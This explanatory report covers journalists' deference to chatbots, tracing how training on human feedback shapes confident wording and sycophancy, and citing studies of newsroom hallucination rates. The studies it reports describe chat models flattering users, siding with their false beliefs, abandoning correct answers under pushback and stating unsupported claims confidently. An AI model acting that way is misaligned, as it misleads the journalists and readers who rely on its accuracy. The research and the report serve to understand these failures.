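# Chatbots in News Organisations: Why Journalists Defer to Them and How Human Oversight Can Work

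## Chatbots in the newsroom and the meaning of deference

Chatbots are computer programs that answer requests written in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists have used them to summarise documents, translate interviews, draft articles and suggest headlines. Chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong, and a news organisation publishes any errors its staff miss under its own name. Editors therefore have a practical interest in how readily journalists accept a chatbot's output and who catches its errors. Researchers in psychology and computing also study these questions.

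Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. This training enables them to write. A chat model is an LLM trained further, partly on people's choices between answers, to respond to requests in everyday words. Chat models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements that look like fact but have no support in the source material or the world.

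### From templates to chat models

Automated news is older than chat models. In March 2014 an earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the *Los Angeles Times*, at 6:25 in the morning. Slate (2014) reported that he found a short article about the quake written by Quakebot, a program he had created, glanced over it and pressed "publish". It was online within about three minutes. Whenever the US Geological Survey (USGS) sent an alert about a large enough earthquake, Quakebot put the data into a pre-written template and held the text for an editor. The article included the distance from the epicentre to Sacramento, 348 miles, but the program could not find out whether anyone was hurt. By noon reporters and editors had updated the post 71 times.

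The news agency Associated Press (AP) automated a different routine, its articles on company earnings. Its staff had been writing about 300 a quarter, and when AP announced the change it expected software to supply up to 4,400. Roush (2015) reported in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* that analysts at one firm built a feed of figures from company filings and press releases, and another firm's software assembled articles from the feed by rules that AP editors had helped to set. White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an interview on AP's own site, put the output at more than 3,000 articles a quarter. The editor in charge told White that testing before the launch had turned up a fair number of errors, that AP and its partners had fixed the causes, and that almost the only errors left came from a wrong number entered at the start. She also said the automated articles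 had fewer errors than the manual ones. AP was describing its own project, but the claim is plausible for articles whose wording people had settled and tested beforehand.

Wrong source data can still lead to a false story. In June 2017 Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. Researchers had been updating its details in the USGS database, and the update set off an automatic alert. The newspaper told iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalism ethics, that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication, but the story still went out, along with an automated tweet. According to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, the alert emails state that no seismologist has reviewed them.

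Both systems needed programmers to build them, and each did one job. A reporter can now use a chatbot by typing a request. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, note that journalists would have found such technology hard to access before ChatGPT, and that outside highly structured subjects, such as match reports, it did not spread because news is unpredictable. Nishal and Diakopoulos (2023), in *Envisioning the Applications and Implications of Generative AI for News Media*, observed that publishers had begun to use models for substantial drafts that gave advice or discussed matters of opinion, whereas templates had only turned structured data into sentences.

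This changes what an editor has to look for. The editor of a template article knows that errors are likely to be in the numbers and names that fill the slots, but any part of a chat model's draft could be wrong, including a quotation, a job title or a motive. AP could also test its templates before launch and fix a fault once for all later articles, whereas a reporter's request to a chat model is usually one that nobody has tried before.

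### One story from research to publication

Suppose a reporter on a local newspaper receives the council's 200-page draft budget and wants to know whether there is a story in it. The reporter could start by asking a chat model to summarise the budget, answer questions about it or suggest which items look newsworthy, all uses that Nishal and Diakopoulos proposed. If the summary says that two libraries will close, only the reporter is checking that claim at this stage, and a reporter who has not read the budget has nothing to check it against. Nishal and Diakopoulos warned that a confident answer can lead to over-reliance, especially when the user does not know the original text.

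The reporter then interviews a librarian, a councillor and a parent, and software can transcribe the recordings. When the reporter starts writing, a chat model can turn notes into an outline or a full first draft, or suggest edits to a draft the reporter has written unaided. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes a "newspaper model" in which the reporter is mostly responsible for accuracy. An editor looks for weak sourcing and faulty logic and questions doubtful claims, but does not check every fact. The copy desk corrects style and grammar and, at some papers, checks basic facts against written sources, which an online textbook from NC State University describes as spot-checking. Magazines have traditionally used a fact-checker who had no part in the reporting to compare each claim, line by line, with the reporter's source material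 and sometimes interview people again.

Publishing an article also involves writing a headline, a summary, social media posts and perhaps a translation. A chat model can write all of these, and some organisations have built one into this step. Bastian and colleagues mention that the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK offers article summaries generated by OpenAI's software. An editor's approval of the article does not cover the summary, so somebody has to read that as well.

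Few articles go through all of these people. When Borel and colleagues surveyed outlets that cover science, most of them American, 34 percent assigned fact-checking to designated fact-checkers and 15 percent to copy editors. The rest left it to some combination of the journalists and editors, so at about half of the outlets the people who produced a story also checked it. One veteran science writer compared the older process to a series of nets and said that it had "collapsed to one or two". The figures are from 2018 and cover only science journalism, but the newspaper model is weak wherever it is used because it depends on writers knowing where their sentences came from. If a chat model wrote a sentence, nobody knows where it came from until the reporter finds out. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), describes this as a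 change in the journalist's role from author to validator.

### Deference, automation bias and reliance

Deference means accepting a model's output because the model produced it, without judging it on its merits. If a chatbot's summary of a budget mentions library closures and a reporter includes them in an article without opening the budget, the reporter is deferring to the model, even if the summary is correct.

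Automation bias is an older term from research on aviation and healthcare. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses a fuller definition from earlier work that separates two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice. For example, a reporter whose notes correctly give a council's deficit as £14 million might change the article because a chat model gives £4 million. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reporter might ask the model to check a finished article and stop looking after it returns two spelling mistakes, although the article also puts a councillor in the wrong party.

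Omission errors leave little trace because the user did nothing, but experimenters can measure them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines with the help of software that issued warnings. Correct support reduced their errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to warn of an error, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people working without it. A prescribing alert is much simpler than a page of prose, so these percentages do not carry over to newsrooms. But the same people made both kinds of error with the same tool, and it helped them considerably when it was right.

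Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A reporter on deadline may distrust the chat model and still paste in its paragraph to save time. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting output that is right. For example, the model may correctly point out that a figure in the article does not match the budget table, but a reporter with a low opinion of chatbots ignores it and the wrong figure is published. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls under-reliance understudied and potentially just as harmful as over-reliance.

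Deference and over-reliance overlap but are not the same. Someone who accepts a true summary without reading it has deferred but not over-relied, while someone who checks a false summary carefully and misses the mistake has over-relied without deferring. The distinction matters when researchers count errors. Suppose that 95 of 100 summaries are accurate. A reporter who accepts all 100 without looking will be right 95 times without exercising any judgement, which is a better record than many careful people manage. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same point that users of highly accurate systems may perform well merely by complying. It reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

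Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can inspect, correct or stop AI output and is responsible for the result. An editor who reads a sample of automatic summaries each morning, and can withdraw any of them, exercises oversight. The stricter form requires a human in the loop, a person who must approve each output before anyone uses or publishes it. Quakebot had a human in the loop, at least officially, when it reported the 1925 earthquake.

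### Expert in news, novice in model output

A non-expert user is someone without technical training in AI, so a court reporter with twenty years' experience can be one. Expertise in journalism is separate from knowledge of AI because reporters learn to judge people and documents. They ask how a source knows something, what the source stands to gain and whether the source has been right before, and they notice when a press officer avoids a question. A chat model gives them few such cues. It can present a fabrication in the same fluent and confident language as a fact, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users come to mistake polish for reliability. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. The lawyers knew how to read a case but had not learned that the tool could invent one.

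Journalists face a further difficulty because chat models can write like them. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce newsroom vocabulary, the usual order of information in a news story and even one organisation's house style. In a newsroom, text that follows house style has normally been through an editor, so journalists learn from experience to read such text as already checked. Sorrentino and colleagues say that this inference "is not irrational", and they are right, because it was a good rule for as long as only colleagues wrote that way. Their account draws on 209 publications from several disciplines, and they present it as one possible interpretation. It explains how deference could arise in a newsroom, but not how often it does.

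Knowledge of the subject still helps. A reporter who has covered the council for years will question a deficit of £4 million, however the prose sounds. Technical training has limits because, as Bastian and colleagues note, even experts find the inner workings of an LLM hard to understand. They still want journalists to have at least a basic technical understanding of the tools that produce and distribute news, and think journalists can no longer use not being programmers as an excuse.

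### Why errors in news do more harm

When a chat model gives someone a wrong answer at home, the error may go no further. If a news organisation uses that answer in a story, the error reaches the public, and it often concerns a named person. A councillor wrongly named in a newspaper story as having proposed library closures has to deal with the consequences, and neighbours who read the story have no reason to doubt it.

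Around half of the outlets that Borel and colleagues surveyed did not fact-check aggregated content, meaning material taken from other publications. An error that one newspaper's editor misses may therefore go unchecked when other outlets copy the article.

Corrections often reach fewer people than the errors they correct. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019), a survey of existing research, concluded that corrected stories never reach as far as the originals, though it also found little research on the subject. Silverman (2012), who ran a blog on media errors, described a case in which NBC New York tweeted that the city's police had ordered the broadcaster's helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests. The police denied it and NBC tweeted corrections, but a chart of the traffic showed that these reached fewer people than the false report. The analyst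 who made the chart had also seen corrections reach more people than errors, so "never" is too strong. Editors still cannot rely on a correction to reach the people who read the mistake.

### The worry as stated in 2023

Researchers published concerns about deference within months of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, Sison, Daza and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, assessed the chatbot from the standpoint of human-centred AI, which holds that AI should extend people's abilities and remain under their control. They were chiefly concerned about deliberate deception, such as disinformation campaigns, cheating by students and online fraud, and deference was part of their explanation. They observed that ChatGPT needed hardly any user training and returned a finished text, whereas a search engine returned links. Its answers sounded so natural that users readily trusted them even when they were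 inaccurate. The researchers also wrote that people "tend to defer to computers as 'smarter'", especially when nobody can explain the output.

They asked for humans in the loop to supervise the machine and account for its results, because a machine cannot take responsibility for what it does. They saw this as one reason why ChatGPT should not replace journalists, since it cannot stand by its own reporting or sign it off.

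The paper describes an older version of ChatGPT that had no internet connection and no information from after 2021. Sison and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on specialised news and technical blogs because so little peer-reviewed work existed, and they cited an article in *The Economist* for the remark about deference. They advised developers and users to be aware of the tendency to defer, but did not test whether this awareness helps editors catch more errors.

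## How training on human feedback makes models easy to use and easy to believe

Sison and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT is easy to use and gives natural-sounding answers, qualities that come largely from the way developers train chat models. An LLM trained only to predict text writes fluently but is hard to direct, and the further training that turns it into a chat model largely fixes this. Critics argue that people choosing between answers favour those that sound sure or agree with them, so this training also makes a model easy to believe even when it is wrong.

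The criticism treats three properties of chat models as one: they follow requests written in plain language, state things fluently and without hedging, and tend to agree with the user. A reporter encounters all three in the same chat window, but their causes partly differ. There is strong evidence that human feedback makes models follow requests, but the evidence is mixed for confident wording and disputed for agreement.

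### Learning to follow a request

In the first stage of training, an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage, and developers call it a base model. If a reporter types "Summarise this budget in five points", a base model may write a summary, but it may instead write a list of further exercises, because both are plausible continuations.

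*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list did in a piece of computer code, GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these requests to show the contrast, and GPT-3 could do both tasks if the user worded the request carefully enough, for example by putting worked examples before it (few-shot prompting). To give GPT-3 a fair chance in their tests, two of the researchers competed to find the best text to put before requests, and each spent an hour on it, which few reporters on deadline would do.

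OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the further training. They wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests paired with such answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The program still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers.

For each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs with a preferred answer in each. OpenAI trained a second program, the reward model, on these rankings. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which is higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.

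In the last stage, the SFT model generated answers to about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored them in place of the contractors, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the SFT version, because a model trained only to raise its score can learn to give bad answers that score well. Collecting choices, fitting a reward model to them and training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

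Training on human feedback made InstructGPT easier to use than GPT-3 and more accurate on a kind of task that reporters often need. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. InstructGPT more often followed explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

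Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for part of the improvement. Raters preferred GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt to GPT-3 without one, liked the SFT model better still, and liked the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) best. The SFT and RLHF models were both trained from GPT-3, so this is good evidence that training on human examples and choices makes models easier to instruct.

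The contractors were poorly placed to judge some other qualities. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They usually had not written the request and could not see where anyone would use the answer. To save money, OpenAI mostly had only one person judge each comparison. It prioritised helpfulness during training, and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Under these conditions, a contractor comparing two summaries of a council budget could more easily tell which read better than which was right.

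### How a small preference grows in training

A reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the rewards are equal, the probability that raters choose A is 50 percent. The difference between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

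The last stage of training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × (drift from the earlier model).

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the price of moving. At the best point, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. This requires r − β ln(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution:

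new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reporter asks whether the council will close any libraries. Answer A is "The council will close two libraries." Answer B is "The budget suggests that two libraries may close, but it does not record a decision." If raters prefer Answer A, the more confident one, 60 percent of the time, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is ln(1.5), about 0.41. Suppose also that the earlier model was equally likely to write either answer. With β = 0.1, the new odds in favour of Answer A are exp(ln(1.5)/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

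The new model would write the confident answer 98 percent of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the hedged one. With β = 0.5 it would write the confident answer 69 percent of the time, and with β = 1, 60 percent, the same as the share of raters who chose it. The result also depends on the earlier model. If that model wrote the confident answer only once in 100 attempts, training with β = 0.1 would raise this to about 37 in 100.

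The calculation doesn't take into account whether the libraries will close. If 60 percent of raters chose the more accurate answer, training would boost accuracy by the same amount. Whether the training helps or harms depends on what the raters' choices have in common.

The meaning of β varies between papers. In the formula above, as in Ouyang and colleagues' work, a small β allows the model to move far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write exp(β × r), so a large β does this, and 0.1 here corresponds to 10 in their notation. They also point out that the formula describes an ideal, because real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and real training only approximates the optimum.

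### Where confident wording comes from

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, goes furthest in blaming human feedback for confident errors. DeVilling argues that raters reward answers that are helpful, complete and polished and mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to assert things whether or not they have grounds. In one example, a model states the time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologises when the user objects. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and DeVilling argues that rewarding models for satisfying users builds in the same indifference. The paper is a philosophical argument and offers no new data on what raters choose.

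Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias in four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a public reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 4.47 percent of the preferred texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 percent compared with 2.72 percent. The raters were therefore biased against doubt, but they did not favour displays of certainty either and tended to prefer plain statements.

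The differences are small, but training can enlarge them. In pairwise comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, raters preferred hedged text 8 percent less often than text that expressed certainty. If that means a split of 54 to 46, the same arithmetic as in the library example gives odds of about 5 to 1. The public reward model's scores were more lopsided than the raters' choices. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one about 360 times as often, far more than they actually did. The researchers may have exaggerated the effect by scoring bare openings such as "I think it's", with no answer attached.

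They also compared three versions of GPT-3. The base and SFT versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. This supports the view that RLHF changed the wording, though they could separate SFT from RLHF in only one family of models. Without a special instruction, few answers from any of the models they tested in 2023 contained either kind of expression. Most were plain statements, which readers also tend to take as confident.

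Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, most of them close to the best available. They introduced the same answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models were on average 22.6 percent less accurate at ranking it above a wrong one.

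Fein and colleagues largely corrected this by finding a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to hedging and subtracting it. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how much its wording would change.

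Raters' instructions also affect how confident a model sounds. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility". RLHF seems to have made the model less assertive in this case because of what OpenAI asked raters to reward, whereas DeVilling treats confident assertion as a structural consequence of RLHF.

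GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, answered the same question by stating that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off. A model can therefore state falsehoods fluently and without hedging before it receives any human feedback. Base models learn fluency from the text they predict, and most text contains few qualifications. Feedback can then make their wording more or less cautious.

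How confident a model sounds is also separate from the probabilities it assigns internally. Researchers call a model calibrated if the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are correct about 70 percent of the time. DeVilling notes that a perfectly calibrated model could still state all of those answers as fact, and a reader who believed them all would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

Several papers report that later training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that supervised fine-tuning on instructions and RLHF make their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes this partly to benchmarks that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average,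 while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses. The paper also reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A reporter who asks a chatbot to check its own summary may therefore get a less critical reading than one who pastes the summary in as someone else's.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that reward models often score highly confident answers above others, whether or not they are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning tended to leave models calibrated, with confidence that matched their accuracy, while training against a reward made them overconfident. The paper also tested six leading models. For five of them, stated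 confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. The task was narrow, guessing an author's age, but the result is a reason not to rely on asking a chatbot how sure it is.

Human raters cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. Developers also train models on problems such as mathematics, where software checks the answer and no rater reacts to the tone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this training, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), also made models more overconfident. The models in that study were already overconfident before this training, with an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on mathematical problems. This seems to conflict with the claim that base models are well calibrated, but the difference between multiple-choice questions and mathematics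 may explain the discrepancy.

### The case that raters teach sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. If a reporter asks a chatbot about a council's budget document and mentions a suspicion that the council is hiding library closures, the answer may support that suspicion more than the document justifies.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the evidence for the claim that human preferences cause sycophancy. The researchers tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?",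 Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

To find out why, they analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used for training. An LLM labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. No feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest influences, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, which contradicts DeVilling's claim that truth plays no part in the reward.

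In another test, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored possible replies to users who stated misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for explanations over curt answers. Corrections with explanations are also more useful to reporters.

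Some forms of sycophancy increased during RLHF with this reward model. But when the researchers instead generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Sycophancy was already present before RLHF began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed. Later papers often cite the work for the simpler claim that human feedback is the cause.

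Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how human feedback could increase sycophancy. They divide the possible answers to a request containing a false belief into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In the notation used above, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. Under gentle training, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can be enough. The effect also depends on the earlier model, because training has little to amplify if that model almost never agrees with a false belief.

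They then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap, and it depends on the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins. Winning a majority in most kinds of comparison doesn't guarantee agreeing answers the higher reward. Suppose they win 55 percent of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth. The log odds are about +0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the correcting answers get the higher reward.

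Shapira and colleagues measured public reward models on factual questions and found that answers agreeing with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of requests. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those requests and reduced it on the rest. This confirms that selecting for reward can increase sycophancy, but on most requests the reward models favoured correction. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when users rate answers to their own requests, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. They have not tested this. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a chatbot's user would be a riskier signal than an outside rater's judgement.

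Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy is harder to remove from a reward model than the bias against hedging. They tested each reward model only on questions it could answer correctly, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models gave the user's answer the highest reward between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Subtracting an internal pattern had worked for the bias against hedging, but it failed for sycophancy because it also made the models agree less with users who were right.

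### The case for looking earlier in training

Testing only a finished chat model cannot show which stage of training made it sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) therefore tested three families of small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a version from each stage. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how often it flattered or shielded people who asked for personal advice. Higher percentages in the table mean more sycophancy.

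| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
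| Flatters or shields the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Between the base model and the end of SFT, agreement with opinions and flattery both rose in all three families, while the rate of giving up correct answers fell. SFT did not always cause that fall. In SmolLM3 the rate had dropped to 24.5 percent after an intermediate stage of training, and SFT raised it again to 53.4 percent. OLMo 3's largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions, came from RLVR, which uses no human choices.

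Yang and colleagues also found an internal pattern linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three families, SFT data and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four most sycophantic datasets in each family came from SFT. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences. The preferences were still somewhat biased, since preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three families.

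The study covered only small models, and much of their SFT data came from larger chat models that had already been through preference training, so raters' preferences could have entered through that data. The preference training also used newer methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, so the study does not directly test the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

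The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, and they measured both increases and decreases, depending on the request. Yang and colleagues measured how sycophantic the model was before that training, and they also found both increases and decreases afterward. On present evidence, preference training can increase sycophancy but is unlikely to be its main source in the models that researchers have been able to follow from start to finish. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the large commercial models that most journalists use.

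### Automated judges and user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), re-examined raters' choices with a stricter definition of sycophancy, counting agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. It used three collections of human choices between answers, including Anthropic's, which Sharma and colleagues had also drawn on. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

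Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On valid factual claims, where it makes sense to reward agreement, the difference was above 14 points in the first two collections. But on invalid moral or personal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for agreement thus seems to depend on who they are and what their task is, much as the preference for hedging did at OpenAI.

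Some developers now replace human raters with LLMs that judge answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an LLM to write such criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony criteria rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 values, and separately on opposite criteria. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9 percent after training on the original criteria and 36.9 percent after training on the opposites. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction to a judge can make a model more sycophantic even when no human preference for flattery is involved, but it doesn't show how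 often this happens in practice.

The largest effect they measured arose after training, when they gave 14 chat models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of 7. A profile of a different person made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

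The way users phrased their messages also affected how often the models agreed inappropriately. Without any profile, the models did so for 34.2 percent of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0 percent of those that showed a lot. The users were synthetic and the researchers designed the messages to provoke agreement, so newsrooms should not expect the same rates. But the results suggest that a reporter who asks a chatbot to confirm that the council is hiding closures is more likely to get false support than one who asks what is in the budget for libraries and invites correction.

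## Errors models make on journalistic tasks

Chat models make errors often enough for their persuasive wording to matter. In 2025 several teams measured how often AI tools go wrong on journalistic tasks, from searching documents to answering questions about the news. They compared the tools' answers directly with the sources, without a reporter first correcting or misusing them. The results therefore describe the errors a checker would face, but not how many a checker would catch.

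### Questions about a set of documents

The test in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) came closest to an investigative reporter's work. The researchers collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025 they asked three tools questions about these documents. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents for relevant passages and wrote answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). NotebookLM also attached citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the full text of all the documents at once, about 923,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

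The researchers' five questions ranged from broad to narrow. In the broadest, they asked for the dominant arguments for banning TikTok. In a narrower one, they asked for a comparison between the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* and a *Washington Post* article about the case. In the narrowest, they asked for the arguments in the court case point by point, with testimonies, data and page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One researcher then checked all 40 answers for hallucinations, sentence by sentence.

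| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, which must be a slip because ChatGPT produced only ten answers. The percentages are the same either way. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained a hallucination, and the averages imply about 36 hallucinations overall. The researchers classed half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and five as alarming, meaning badly distorted or made up. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

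Few of the errors were wrong names or numbers. The researchers used an existing classification with categories for misstated figures and dates, but almost all the errors they found fell under "miscellaneous". Two patterns accounted for many of these. The tools described documents in ways the text did not support, for example by calling an article "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers expressed at a hearing. Even when a tool hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as", it left out who held that view.

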